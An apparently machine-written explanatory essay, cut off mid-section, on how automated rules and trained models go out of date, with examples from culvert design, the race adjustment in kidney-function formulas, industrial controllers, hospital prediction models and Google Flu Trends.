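# Outdated rules in automated systems: how AI can keep solving yesterday's problems, and what human judgement adds

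## What it means for an automated rule to be out of date

Automated systems make decisions by following rules, which here means any fixed way of getting from a situation to a decision. People write some of these rules, as when a tax office programs a threshold into its software. Computers derive others from past examples, as when a bank's software uses old loans to estimate who is likely to repay a new one. Either way, a rule fits the conditions and purposes of the time when it was made. It is outdated if it stays in use after those conditions or purposes have changed. Software with no faults can apply an outdated rule correctly and still make a decision that is wrong for the present.

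### Old data, old rule, old goal

Suppose a town's engineers use a tool to size new culverts, the pipes or boxes that carry streams under roads. For each site, the tool uses past rainfall records to estimate the 100-year flood, which the stream has a 1% chance of exceeding in any one year. It then selects the cheapest pipe that can carry that much water. This is close to real practice. Caltrans' *Highway Design Manual* (2020), the handbook of California's transport department, calls for checking a culvert against two floods. A flood with a 10% yearly chance must not raise the water above the top of the inlet, and a flood with a 1% yearly chance must not cause objectionable backing-up upstream or objectionable water speeds at the outlet.

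The town's tool can go out of date because its data are old. Storms have grown heavier since the gauges recorded the rainfall, so the flow that the tool labels a 1% flood now comes more often. Indiana's state climatologist, Beth Hall, estimated that a 100-year event of 20 years ago might now be a 50-year event (Sommer, 2026, *Midwest is overwhelmed by rainfall caused by rising temps*). That would double the yearly chance from 1% to 2%. Much American design relies on figures with the same weakness. Atlas 14, the current rainfall atlas from NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, assumes that extreme rainfall does not change significantly over time. Its successor, Atlas 15, drops the assumption and adds projections to 2100. *Projected changes in rare extreme precipitation design values in the United States* warns that designs based on Atlas 14 values may underperform as the climate warms. If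 old data are the only problem, new rainfall figures will fix it, because the town still wants protection against the 1% flood and still wants the water to pass quickly under the road.

Fresh data do not help if the rule itself is out of date. The town chose 1% when the road was a cheap lane that a crew could rebuild in days. The lane has since become the only way to a hospital, and a washout would now cost far more than a bigger pipe, though the rainfall need not have changed. The 1% figure served a background reason, meaning the purpose behind the rule's wording. Caltrans says the purpose of such flood standards is to provide protection in proportion to the importance of the highway, the potential damage to property and the safety of traffic. When the importance of the road changes, the same purpose requires a different number. The State of Oklahoma's *Design Storm Selection Guidelines*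 include part of that adjustment, which a tool with one fixed percentage lacks. Under the guidelines, a collector road, which links local streets to main roads, needs drainage for a 10% flood if it carries up to 3,000 vehicles a day, and for the rarer 4% flood if it carries more.

The goal can also be out of date, even when the rainfall figures and the percentage both suit the road. After floods in the villages downstream, for example, the town may now want to hold water back and release it slowly, but the tool will still do a very good job of selecting pipes that carry water away fast.

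Drainage engineers have seen this change more than once. Urbonas (1999) recalled in *Two Decades of Stormwater Management Evolution* that on-site detention, which stores storm water in basins near where it falls, appeared in the United States in the late 1960s and early 1970s. It was then a revolutionary alternative to ever-larger pipes, and many practitioners objected that they had never had to do it before. Its aim was to limit the peak rate of flow. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, later described a newer aim of reducing the total volume of runoff by letting it soak into the ground. Basins that limit the peak at one site do not reduce the volume, and several together can still cause flooding downstream. The UK government's *National standards for sustainable drainage systems* likewise call for designers to manage runoff as close to its source as practicable,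 in contrast to pipes that carry it away as quickly as possible.

In ordinary speech, "outdated" covers all of these failures. Headwaters Economics' *Why stream crossing standards matter* estimates that 30 US states still apply outdated standards to new culverts. To meet the research group's test, a state must have a mandatory rule, applied statewide, on the passage of fish and other aquatic life or on designs that imitate the natural stream. A state could use the newest rainfall figures and still fail that test because its standard omits a goal the group thinks it should include.

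### Training, objectives and proxies

The town's engineers could write the culvert tool as a formula, or they could train a model. Training means giving a computer many past cases with the right answers and adjusting the numbers inside the model until its outputs come close to those answers. The trained model is a rule, just as the formula is. After deployment, when people use the model on new cases, it keeps applying what its developers fitted to the original records, even in its tenth year, unless someone retrains it. Developers usually test a model on cases they kept out of training, but if those cases come from the same years as the training cases, the test reveals little about how the model will age. Holzinger and Colletti (2026) point out in *Drift Happens* that a model can score well on such a test and fail on later data.

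Each such system has an objective, the quantity its builders set it to maximize or minimize. For a trained model, this is typically the error on the training cases. For the culvert tool, it is the cost of a pipe that can carry the 1% flood. The town wants a road that stays open and houses that stay dry. Nobody can put that into a formula directly, so engineers use a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. Here the proxy is the peak flow the pipe can carry.

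A proxy can stop tracking what it stands for. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, described a well-known case in an essay written during the Covid-19 pandemic. In 2008 researchers at Google found that searches about flu correlated with the spread of the illness in a region, and Google built a model to predict outbreaks from them. By 2013 the model was overpredicting flu by a factor of two, and Google ended the project in 2015. Google has released few details, so the cause remains uncertain, but CSET attributes the error to changes in people's search habits, caused partly by Google's changes to its own product.

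### Covariate, label and concept shift

Statisticians call a difference between the training data and the data in use a distribution shift. Write X for the input to a model and Y for the right answer. P(X) is then how often each input occurs, P(Y) is how often each answer is the right one, and P(Y|X) is the probability of each answer for a given input. The chance of meeting a particular input together with a particular answer splits in two ways:

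P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X) = P(Y) × P(X|Y)

If the data change, at least one factor on each side must have changed, and the names of the shifts record which.

In **covariate shift**, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. For example, X could be the rain in a storm and Y the peak flow in the stream. Covariate shift occurs if heavy storms become more common but a given storm still produces the same peak flow. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night. Covariate shift can cause harm even though the right answers stay the same, because the model receives more inputs of kinds that were rare in its training data. The harm is more direct for the culvert tool, because the 1% flood depends on how often storms of each size occur and so changes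 with P(X).

In **label shift**, P(Y), the share of each kind of case, changes while P(X|Y), the way each kind looks, stays the same. Suppose the town trains another model to tell from photographs whether debris has blocked a culvert. In the training pictures, 5% of culverts are blocked, and a dark inlet appears in 80% of the blocked ones and 10% of the clear ones. Among culverts with a dark inlet, the blocked share is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.095), or about 30%, so "clear" is the better guess. Then a stormy year raises the share of blocked culverts to 20%. Blocked and clear culverts look the same as before, but the blocked share among those with a dark inlet is now 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.08), or about 67%, so a model that still labels these culverts clear is wrong about two-thirds of them.

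In **concept shift**, or concept drift, the relation between input and answer, P(Y|X), changes. Urbonas reported that undeveloped land around Denver produces little or no runoff in a storm of the size that comes every two years. After development, even smaller storms produce runoff. In one catchment of 20 square kilometres, hard surfaces covered 1.9% of the ground before development, and planners projected 38% afterwards. For a model whose only input is rainfall, the same rainfall (X) then goes with a different amount of runoff (Y). The Minnesota Pollution Control Agency's *Why does stormwater need to be managed?* describes how roads, roofs and rapid drainage have concentrated runoff over the past century and reduced the amount of water that soaks into the soil.

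P(Y|X) also changed in the photograph example, from 30% to 67%, but this still counts as label shift because the whole change came from the frequency of blockages, and correcting that frequency repairs the model. The type of shift also depends on the model's inputs. If the engineers add the paved share of the land to X, the growth of the town becomes a covariate shift, because the same rain on the same amount of paving still produces the same flow.

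Real cases tend to mix the types. FHWA, the US highway agency, names climate change and land-use change as the two causes of change over time in flood statistics, and a culvert may well face both. Holzinger and Colletti note that the shifts rarely occur in isolation. According to *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026), covariate and label shift are the most popular assumptions because they are intuitive and easy to compute with, though critics have found each too narrow on its own for common tasks. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) adds that the usual definition of a change in P(Y|X) fails where old and new inputs do not overlap. If a storm is heavier than any on record, the old data contain no comparable case, so nobody can establish by comparison whether the answer has changed.

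### Where a change of goal fits

The three shifts are changes in data, while a goal change is a change in what people want from the system and may not affect the data at all.

In the town that now wants to hold water back, the training records pair each site with a pipe that carried the flood away quickly. If the engineers go back and enter the pipe they would choose under the new goal, the same site description is paired with a new pipe. The goal change then appears in the data as concept shift, and retraining can bring the model into line. If nobody updates the records, they keep the old answers, and the tool's selections match those answers as closely as before. The rain and the sites are also the same, so a drift detector, a statistical test that raises an alarm when incoming data or errors differ from a reference period, has no change to detect.

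Some changes of goal can show up in a system's input data. Hodge and colleagues compare a robot that cleans a hospital with one that delivers medical supplies in the same hospital. The two jobs bring the robots into different situations, so a change of job can alter the data they receive. A change in what the town wants would not show up in the culvert tool's data, because its inputs are rainfall and terrain, and neither depends on the town's goals.

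### Rules that were wrong from the start or in the wrong place

An automated rule can give bad answers because it is outdated or because it was always wrong, and an update can make the two faults hard to tell apart. KEDT's *Latest Precipitation Models Still Seem to Underestimate Risk* (2026) reports that most Texas localities for decades took their definition of a 100-year storm from a 1961 atlas. When NOAA published new figures in 2018, the benchmark values west of San Antonio rose by 30 to 40%. Matthew Berg, a scientist at a Houston risk-management firm, attributed such increases partly to a changing climate and partly to better knowledge of a risk that had always been higher than the models showed. If he is right, the 1961 figures were too low from the start and also became outdated as the climate changed.

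In Denver, Urbonas found errors that were mostly in the opposite direction. Engineers there tested drainage plans against "design storms", standard storms that they had constructed from rainfall statistics without checking the results against runoff. Urbonas compared these with a simulation of runoff over 73 years of recorded rain and found that they tended to overestimate peak flows. The published rainfall statistics use the greatest depth for every duration, so a storm built from them combines extremes from many different storms. Newer rain data would not have corrected this, because the method itself was wrong.

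A rule may also be current and correct but applied in the wrong place. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a car designed for American roads and imported to the United Kingdom, where the vehicles, weather and road layout differ. The drainage equivalent would be using a Denver design storm in another region's software. Urbonas held that engineers in each region must fit such storms to their own rainfall and runoff records. Hodge and colleagues list the imported car as a cause of covariate shift, a change in a system's inputs, alongside blurred cameras and fog thicker than the designers expected. An alarm about changed inputs therefore does not show whether the rule is out of date, a person has misapplied it or a sensor has failed.

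### Who detects the change and who decides

People often claim that automation needs humans to notice when its rules are out of date. In an essay during the pandemic, CSET gave one reason for this, arguing that the machine-learning systems of the time coped badly with change and were not good at noticing it. Hodge and colleagues have since reviewed a wide range of techniques for detecting unfamiliar inputs, so the claim needs newer evidence.

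It also treats two questions as one. The first is who can detect that conditions have changed. This is a question of fact, and the answer may depend on the kind of change. Software connected to rain gauges may detect heavier storms as well as an engineer can, or better. The second is who may decide what people want from the system now, which is a question of authority. Rainfall measurements cannot settle how much protection a road deserves, or whether a town should store water on its own land to spare the villages downstream.

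American drainage practice already divides the work this way. NOAA supplies the rainfall estimates, and users, organisations and government agencies decide how far to apply them in their own fields. Headwaters Economics reports that state transport departments often size culverts to balance road safety against cost, while the US Fish and Wildlife Service presses for designs that let fish through. They could therefore choose different culverts for the same stream even with identical rainfall data. Better detection of change would not resolve that disagreement, and proof that people are poor at spotting change would not show that software should decide between those priorities.

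## How written rules outlast their reasons

Suppose a town keeps its 1% flood standard after a quiet lane has become the road to the hospital. The town still follows the wording of its rule, but the rule no longer does what the town made it for. Frederick Schauer, an American legal philosopher, developed a theory of this conflict in his book *Playing by the Rules* (1991). *Rules and the Rule of Law* (Schauer, 1991) gives a shorter version and argues that some mismatch between wording and purpose comes with having rules at all.

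### Why a rule fits some cases badly

In Schauer's account, a rule generalises from a background reason. For example, the reason might be that only responsible people should drive, and the rule might be that nobody under sixteen may drive. Lawmakers set the age knowing that the rule will fit its reason imperfectly. Some fifteen-year-olds would drive responsibly, so the ban is over-inclusive, meaning it covers cases where its reason does not apply. It is also under-inclusive, because it misses cases it should catch, such as reckless seventeen-year-olds.

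A person can treat such a generalisation as a rule of thumb and drop it whenever the reason behind it supports doing something else. Schauer uses "rule" only for a generalisation that people treat as binding, so its wording is itself a reason to act even when the result is wrong. DeCew (1994), in her review of *Playing by the Rules*, discusses a park's ban on vehicles, which is meant to preserve peace and quiet. A military truck mounted as a war memorial would disturb nobody, but on Schauer's view the ban is still a reason to keep it out.

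Rules fit their purpose less well as circumstances change. The US Constitution guarantees a jury in federal civil suits over more than $20, a sum that dates from 1791. Schauer asks why the guarantee should still apply to disputes worth less, in real terms, than $20 was then. Inflation makes the rule too broad by bringing ever smaller disputes under it.

Both errors become more common if the feature named in the rule stops tracking the reason for it. Oklahoma's guidelines, for example, use daily traffic to decide how much drainage a collector road needs. Suppose a county has 100 such roads, and 40 are busy enough to get the stronger drainage. Of those, 36 need it, but the other 4 do not because drivers have an easy detour. Of the 60 quieter roads, 6 need it because they are the only way to somewhere important. The rule is wrong about 10 roads in total. Over twenty years, a new bridge gives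 drivers a detour around 8 more of the busy roads, and clinics open at the far end of 9 more of the quiet ones. Traffic counts hardly change, but the rule is now wrong about 27 roads. It calls for stronger drainage on 12 that do not need it and leaves it out on 15 that do.

### What happens when a rule becomes code

Automation changes a rule of this kind in several steps. O'Reilly's *Sometimes Machines Make Bad Decisions*, a chapter on industrial AI, uses the damper that lets fresh air into an office building as a small example. Recycling indoor air instead saves money when energy is expensive or the weather is extreme, but carbon dioxide builds up if the building is full and too little fresh air comes in.

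An engineer has to turn "expensive" and "very cold" into numerical thresholds and write them as code. In the few lines that the chapter prints, the damper recycles air if the energy price is above 0.15 and the temperature is either above 90 or below 20. The rule in words was to recycle when energy is expensive *or* the air is very hot or cold, but the printed lines require both. They are a fragment of a full program, but someone who had only those lines could not tell whether the difference was deliberate or a mistake.

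The reason can be lost at this point. The lines give no units, and their only comment, "Recycle Air", describes the action but not the reason for it. If energy prices later rise permanently and even the cheapest hour costs more than 0.15, the price test will always be true. The building will then recycle air in all extreme weather, although the engineer meant it to do so only in the expensive hours. Whoever inherits the program must guess whether 0.15 came from a tariff, a budget or a contract, much as an AI agent must guess the purpose of old instructions.

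Full automation also removes the official who used to make exceptions. According to Schauer, American law mostly treats rules as strong presumptions. Officials follow a rule unless a weighty reason against it comes to their attention, and he suggests that they take a quick look for one, a "peek", without reopening the whole question. Similarly, a restaurant that bans dogs can admit a well-behaved guide dog. A program examines only the inputs on its list, so it applies the ban to guide dogs if its programmers did not list them. Coding a rule can therefore make it more rigid than it was when people applied it. Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger (2024), writing in *Skeptic*, argue that people can disobey a guideline if they accept the risk and the responsibility, while hard-coded rules suit changing times poorly. Managers also lose the run of exceptions that would have shown them a rule had begun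 to fit badly.

Some companies automate their rules but keep people who can override them. O'Reilly's chapter describes an aluminium producer that uses an expert system, a program that applies rules collected from specialists, to decide when to feed more or less alumina into each smelting cell. Heat and corrosion destroy sensors inside the cell, so the system relies on changes in electrical resistance. This usually works well, but when the system changes the feed too early or too late and production suffers, the company calls in human experts to override it.

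### The race adjustment in kidney tests

In a well-documented case from kidney medicine, software applied a criterion for two decades before the profession withdrew it. Doctors judge kidney disease by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), or how fast the kidneys filter the blood. Measuring it directly takes a continuous infusion and timed samples, so laboratories usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste compound in the blood. The estimate is imperfect because creatinine levels also depend on muscle, diet and some medicines.

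In 1999 researchers used data from an American study of diet and kidney disease to fit a new formula for estimating kidney function (GFR) from blood creatinine. Black participants had higher creatinine than white participants of the same age, sex and measured GFR, so the widely used short version of the formula multiplied the estimate by 1.21 if the patient was Black. A successor published in 2009 multiplied it by 1.159. The 1999 paper justified the adjustment by citing earlier studies in which Black people had more muscle on average. *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* (Mohottige, Olabisi and Boulware, 2023) found this evidence weak. The muscle studies used convenience samples and did not measure muscle with validated methods, and staff in the diet study had assigned ethnicity by skin colour.

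The multiplier mattered most near a threshold. American patients can qualify for the kidney transplant list once their estimated GFR falls to 20. Under the 2009 formula, a creatinine level that gave a non-Black patient an estimate of 18 gave a Black patient of the same age and sex 18 × 1.159, or about 20.9, so only the non-Black patient qualified. The same happened whenever the unadjusted estimate was between about 17.3 and 20.

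Laboratories seldom measured GFR directly, so they had little chance to notice an error in everyday use of the formula. Black Enterprise's *Restorative Justice Effort Addresses Long Delays In Kidney Transplants For Black Patients* (2026) points out that many doctors may not have known how often such equations affected their decisions, because the equations sit deep in medical software. Researchers challenged the formula by asking what its race term was for. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues, 2026) traces this challenge to scholars in medicine, sociology, anthropology and epidemiology. Studies abroad had also found the formulas badly biased in several countries, including South Africa and Ghana. If the adjustment had reflected a real biological difference between Black and other patients, it should have worked there.

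Replacing the race-based kidney formulas was quick once it began. Two American kidney organisations formed a task force in July 2020. It worked for more than ten months, according to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*, and recommended an equation that researchers had refitted to the data without using race. The trade magazine CLP reported that hundreds of patients and relatives, as well as medical students and clinicians, contributed to the final report in 2021. The national transplant network then required a race-neutral calculation from 27 July 2022, 23 years after the first formula appeared.

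From January 2023, the network made hospitals search for patients whom the old formula had delayed and credit them with the lost waiting time. By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had received a total of 51,061 years, with a median of 1.7 years, according to HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* (2026). The full loss is probably larger, since fewer than one in three Black candidates received any credit, according to AP's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026). Some of the others had lost no time to the formula because their disease was first found when their kidneys had already failed, but some hospitals may have lacked the resources to find old test results. At Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, Obayemi and colleagues counted 274 patients whom the network had identified as candidates for credit. Only 109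 received it, with an average of 2.7 years and a maximum of 21. The hospital could not find the laboratory results it needed for 104 others, and nine had died.

It is harder to settle whether the race term became outdated or was wrong from the start. Between 1999 and 2021, the evidence grew and the profession grew more doubtful about using race, a social category, as a stand-in for biology, but kidneys did not change. Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, argues that removing the term was a mistake. He holds that the old formula led to the same treatment recommendations for Black and non-Black patients with the same measured GFR. He also cites a projection that the new formula will cancel a diagnosis of chronic kidney disease in 5.51 million non-Black adults.

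The two sides disagree about what would justify the term. For Williams, a real statistical pattern in the American data is enough, even if the muscle explanation is wrong. Mohottige and colleagues reply that nobody established why creatinine was higher in those samples, that diet, among other things, may have contributed, and that researchers had no grounds for extending the pattern to every Black patient. Their argument against applying a single multiplier to everyone is the stronger one, but it does not show that the new equation is more accurate for each group. Williams's projection also illustrates how a replacement rule can produce errors of its own.

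### Controllers for plants that had changed

Industrial control is a case where the physical world did change. The standard factory controller adjusts one variable towards one target, and separate controllers often work against each other. Engineers introduced model predictive control to handle many variables and goals together. They write equations that describe how the plant responds, and the controller uses them to predict the results of possible actions and carries out the best one.

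Machines wear and owners replace equipment, but the controller's equations still describe the plant as engineers modelled it unless someone revises them. The controller therefore keeps choosing the best action for that earlier plant, which may be a poor action for the current one. According to O'Reilly's chapter, companies installed many such systems in the 1990s, particularly in chemical plants, and later decommissioned them because they no longer controlled well.

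The chapter gives no plant names, costs or removal dates, and does not identify who first noticed the trouble. It is a practitioner's summary, and is better evidence for the mechanism than for how common the problem was. Still, it suggests why the kidney formula lasted so long. Operators of a badly controlled plant may see the results in temperatures, pressures or product quality. But a kidney estimate of 20.9 looks like any other laboratory result, and the patient whose referral it delays cannot know what the figure should have been.

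### Which defences of rigid rules survive

Rules are usually applied to the letter for the sake of predictability, equal treatment and protection against poor judgement. These are good reasons to have a fixed rule, but much weaker reasons to keep a particular rule after its purpose has lapsed, because its replacement can be just as fixed. For example, the 2021 equation for estimating kidney function leaves a laboratory no more discretion than the old one did.

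People who rely on a predictable rule can have some claim to it even after its reason is gone. DeCew credits Jonathan Adler with the point that a rule raises expectations, so people may fairly complain when someone breaks it, even if the breach doesn't harm the rule's purpose. That supports giving people notice and a period of transition, but not keeping the rule indefinitely. The transplant list is a partial test, because patients rely on their place in the queue. When hospitals began to restore lost waiting time, transplants among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings, while the rate among all other candidates did not change significantly. On that measure, correcting the rule did little to upset other patients' expectations.

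Equal treatment is a weaker reason to keep an outdated rule. Applying a rule to everyone who fits its wording is fair only if the wording still groups people who are alike in the relevant way. The kidney formula treated all Black patients of the same age, sex and creatinine level identically, however much muscle each of them had. According to DeCew, Schauer himself thinks consistency alone is too weak to justify rules, because they can suppress differences that are relevant to the case.

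He puts more weight on the errors that officials make when they are free to depart from a rule. They may be biased, ignorant or confused, and they tend to underestimate how often they are wrong. If a rule produces six mistakes in a thousand cases and free judgement produces ten, the rule is better, even though each of the six looks absurd when it happens. But if conditions change until the rule produces thirty mistakes in a thousand while officials still make ten, free judgement is better. An official who sees one absurd result cannot tell whether the rule is producing six mistakes in a thousand or thirty. Somebody has to count errors across many cases, which is one purpose of expiry dates and review duties.

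Schauer's argument from authority holds up best. He imagines Congress deciding that a minimum age of 35 for senators would now serve the rule's purpose better than 30. Even if Congress were right, he says, it would have no power to ignore the number in the Constitution, because applying a rule and revising it are different jobs. By the same logic, finding that a rule is outdated does not give a clerk or a program the right to rewrite it. But the argument assumes that someone else has the power to revise the rule and uses it. Officials who cannot change a rule can at least bend it in the worst cases and complain to those who can change it. When software takes over their work, more depends on the people who can revise the rule, and they may hear less about how it is failing.

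The English writer G. K. Chesterton gave the best-known warning against hasty revision. In *The Thing* (1929), he imagines a reformer who sees no use for a fence across a road and wants to remove it. Chesterton would refuse until the reformer could explain why somebody had put it there. He accepted that someone who knows the purpose may rightly conclude that it was bad, or that the fence no longer serves it. He was therefore asking reformers to investigate before they act, and someone who has shown that the original reason has lapsed has done so.

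Code can make that inquiry very hard, because the explanation may have been lost when the code replaced the official who knew it. The race term was easier to challenge than an unexplained 0.15 in a ventilation program, because the 1999 paper gave the reason for it and cited the studies behind it, which critics could read. Where no such record exists, people can still examine what a rule does now by comparing decisions made with and without it. The kidney task force did something similar when it weighed rival equations partly by how closely they matched measured GFR. But such a comparison detects only the effects that someone thinks to measure, so it can miss another purpose the rule serves.

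## How training ties a model to the period of its data

The 1.21 in the old kidney formula was the number that best fitted the patients in one study. Trained models are fitted in the same way, except that a computer fits thousands or millions of numbers at once, few of which anyone can interpret. The model describes the cases in its training data. Whether it also describes this year's cases depends on how much has changed since, which varies greatly from task to task.

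### Choosing the model that fits the past

Statisticians call the usual recipe for training empirical risk minimisation. Developers collect n past cases, each with an input x and a right answer y. They also choose a loss L, a number that measures how bad an output is, such as 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a mistake. The computer then searches a family of possible models for the one with the smallest average loss on those cases:

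chosen model = the f that minimises (1/n) × [L(f(x₁), y₁) + … + L(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

This sum gives every case the same weight regardless of its date, so a flood from 1975 counts as much as one from last year. It cannot include floods that have not happened yet. Developers want a low loss on future cases, and the average loss over past cases is a good substitute only if the future resembles the past.

A held-out test guards against a model that has merely memorised its training cases, but not against ageing. Write R_old for the model's expected loss on fresh cases from the training period, and R_new for its expected loss on cases from the period of use. Then:

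R_new = R_old + (R_new − R_old)

A held-out test from the same years as the training data estimates R_old. The difference in brackets is how much worse the model performs because it has aged, and a developer can't learn anything about it from more test cases from the old period, however many they collect.

*Episode- and Hospital-Level Modeling of Pan-Resistant Healthcare-Associated Infections (2020–2024)* reports tests of a model on cases from the same years as its training data and on cases from the following year. The results are given as AUROC, the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The researchers split the cases from 2020 to 2023 into five parts and tested the model on each part after training it on the other four. The AUROC was 0.924 in these tests, but 0.586 on cases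 from 2024, not much better than guessing.

There were only 60 cases in the 2024 group, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.47 to 0.70. The share of infections that resisted all the drugs had also halved, from 75.7% to 37.6%. That label shift alone cannot explain the fall, because the AUROC depends on how the model scores each kind of case, not on how common each kind is. Either the infections had changed in other ways too, or the first score had overestimated the model's performance. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2026), who present software for studying such shifts in *dashi*, call this kind of breakdown a "silent failure" because the system keeps producing predictions without any warning.

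### Why the more accurate model can lose more

A little arithmetic shows what a concept shift can do to a model that nobody updates. Suppose the model answers yes or no and is wrong on a share e of cases. Conditions then change so that the right answer flips on a random share d of cases, while the inputs and the model stay the same. The model is now wrong if it was wrong before and the answer did not flip, or if it was right before and the answer did flip. Its new error is:

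e(1 − d) + (1 − e)d = e + d(1 − 2e)

If d is 10%, a model with a 5% error rate rises to 14%, and one with a 20% error rate rises to 26%. The more accurate model loses nine points and the other only six, because the more accurate one had more right answers to lose. It is still the better model, but its advantage shrinks from 15 points to 12. Guessing is wrong half the time, so the models' leads over guessing fall from 45 and 30 points to 36 and 24, a drop of 20%, or 2d, in each case.

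This illustration assumes that there are only two possible answers, that the inputs do not change, and that the flips fall equally often on cases the model had right and cases it had wrong. The last assumption seldom holds for real changes. In the county roads example, all 17 changes fell on roads that the traffic rule had been getting right, so its errors rose by 17. If the flips fell only on cases that the weaker model had been getting wrong, its error would drop from 20% to 10% without anyone improving it.

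### Yearbooks, reviews and research papers

Holzinger and Colletti measured how models age using real collections of dated material. They divided each collection into periods, trained a model on everything up to the end of one period, and tested it on every period, earlier and later. They repeated this with later cutoffs and arranged the scores in a grid, called a drift matrix, with a row for each training cutoff and a column for each test period. Scores on the diagonal come from unseen cases in the last training period, and scores to the right of it come from later periods. Their measure of ageing, called decay, is the average score on the diagonal minus the average score to the right of it.

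The longest collection holds 37,921 portraits of American high-school seniors from 1905 to 2013, and the task is to classify each pupil as male or female. The study compared 21 networks. Some were convolutional networks, which detect small local patterns anywhere in an image. Others were plain networks, which treat the image as a list of pixels and ignore which ones are neighbours. The study also included networks that other developers had pretrained on large general image collections, with only a final layer fitted to the yearbooks.

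| Network | Accuracy in the training period | Accuracy on later years | Points lost | Share of lead over guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest convolutional network | 92.7% | 79.0% | 13.7 | 32% |
| Medium convolutional network | 92.3% | 78.4% | 13.9 | 33% |
| ConvNeXt-S (pretrained) | 79.8% | 70.6% | 9.2 | 31% |
| Smallest plain network | 69.4% | 62.3% | 7.1 | 37% |
| DINOv3-S (pretrained) | 65.8% | 57.9% | 7.9 | 50% |

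The first four columns are based on the study's results, and the last shows the points lost as a share of the network's original lead over 50%. The convolutional networks started at just under 93% accuracy and lost about 14 points when tested on later years, while the smallest plain network lost 7.1 points. Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the features which make a network accurate in its own period are also the first to lose their meaning as hairstyles, clothing and image quality change. They support this with maps of the pixels that most affect each network's output. With training data up to 1970, the convolutional network relied on two small spots at the eyes, while the plain network relied on the whole frame.

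The last column weakens that conclusion. The convolutional networks lost no larger a share of their lead over guessing than the smallest plain network did, and a much smaller share than DINOv3-S. The arithmetic above would produce much of the difference in points even if every network depended equally on period details. The most distant years give the paper's interpretation better support, because the networks that started ahead lose their advantage and all of them end up close to guessing. Averaged over all later years, though, the convolutional networks were still the most accurate, and choosing the smallest plain network for its steadiness would have meant about 17 points less accuracy.

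The losses also depended on the cutoff year, not just on age. The convolutional networks lost 16.7 points on average with a cutoff of 1944. But with a cutoff of 1978, 18 of the 21 networks did better on later years than on 1978 itself, apparently because the 1978 portraits were harder to classify than most that followed.

The second collection was a sample of 300,000 Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023, and the models predicted each review's star rating from its text. Networks that processed the words in order fitted the training period best, but their error grew fastest on later reviews. For one of them, the average squared error, weighted so that each star rating counted equally, rose from about 0.70 to 0.82. The error of networks that ignored word order rose less, from about 0.76 to between 0.83 and 0.85, but ended slightly higher.

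Models that sorted research papers into seven fields, using titles and abstracts from 2000 to 2025, aged much less. Most had an average AUROC of about 97 or 98 on a scale of 100 and lost about 3 points on later years, whatever their design. The two exceptions lost 6.5 and 7.3 points. Holzinger and Colletti explain that a paper's field depends largely on its vocabulary, which the models' underlying language encoders had already learned.

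A loss of 3 points in AUROC is not directly comparable with a loss of 14 points in accuracy. The test was also easier than real life because most of the models used an encoder published in 2019, which gave even a model with a "cutoff" of 2000 indirect access to the language of much later years. Even so, the contrast with the yearbooks is large enough to show that a model's age alone is not enough to predict how long it will stay reliable.

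### Hospital models that nobody updated

Some of the best recent measurements come from hospitals, because they date every record and soon learn most outcomes. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, used data from 409,307 emergency visits to Perth Children's Hospital in Western Australia. Their model uses what a nurse records on arrival to estimate how likely each child is to need admission. The sum of these probabilities is a forecast of how many beds will be needed. For example, three children with probabilities of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 count as 1.2 beds.

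The team trained the model on visits from the year to June 2019 and then tested it on the next five years of visits in order. Without any update, its forecasts were off by an average of 2.7 admissions a day in 2019 and 10.6 a day in the first half of 2024. The hospital admitted about 38 children a day through its emergency department, so the later error was more than a quarter of that number.

The AUROC fell much less, from 0.852 to 0.799. The old model could still rank the children fairly well by their need for a bed, but its probabilities had become too low. A manager who checked only the ranking would have missed most of the problem. Most of the decline in performance came after January 2022, when Western Australia had its first large Covid-19 wave. The study was a simulation on real records, and no bed manager acted on the forecasts.

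*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four systems in use at a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed them. The one that predicted sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, had an AUROC of 0.80 before deployment, 0.79 in its first six months and 0.75 after that. Its calibration slope, which should be 1, fell from 0.99 to 0.86 to 0.69. A slope below 1 means high estimates of risk tend to be too high and low ones too low. As in Perth, the probabilities became less accurate before the ranking did.

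The decline in these systems' performance was more closely linked to missing and late inputs, such as recent vital signs and pending laboratory results, than to changes in the patients. A model's performance can therefore decline because staff enter the same facts at a different time of day. The study shows only an association, and because it does not name the systems, outsiders cannot check what had changed on the wards.

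Other medical models have lost accuracy at very different rates. *Prediction of antimicrobial resistance from MALDI-TOF mass spectra using machine learning* found that models for spotting drug-resistant bacteria became less accurate within 6 to 12 months. In *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, researchers trained a separate model on each year of data from Hong Kong's intensive care units from 2008 to 2017, then tested them all on patients from 2018. The model trained on 2008 data still had an AUROC of 0.852 for predicting death. The model trained on 2013 data scored highest, at 0.881, compared with 0.878 for the one trained on 2017 data.

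### Google Flu Trends and Zillow

Two well-known failures are harder to interpret because the companies never released their models. Google designed Flu Trends, the search-based model described earlier, to predict the CDC's figure for the share of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. (The CDC is the US public health agency.) The model's errors began well before they made headlines in 2013. *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014) reports that its estimates were higher than the CDC's in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011.

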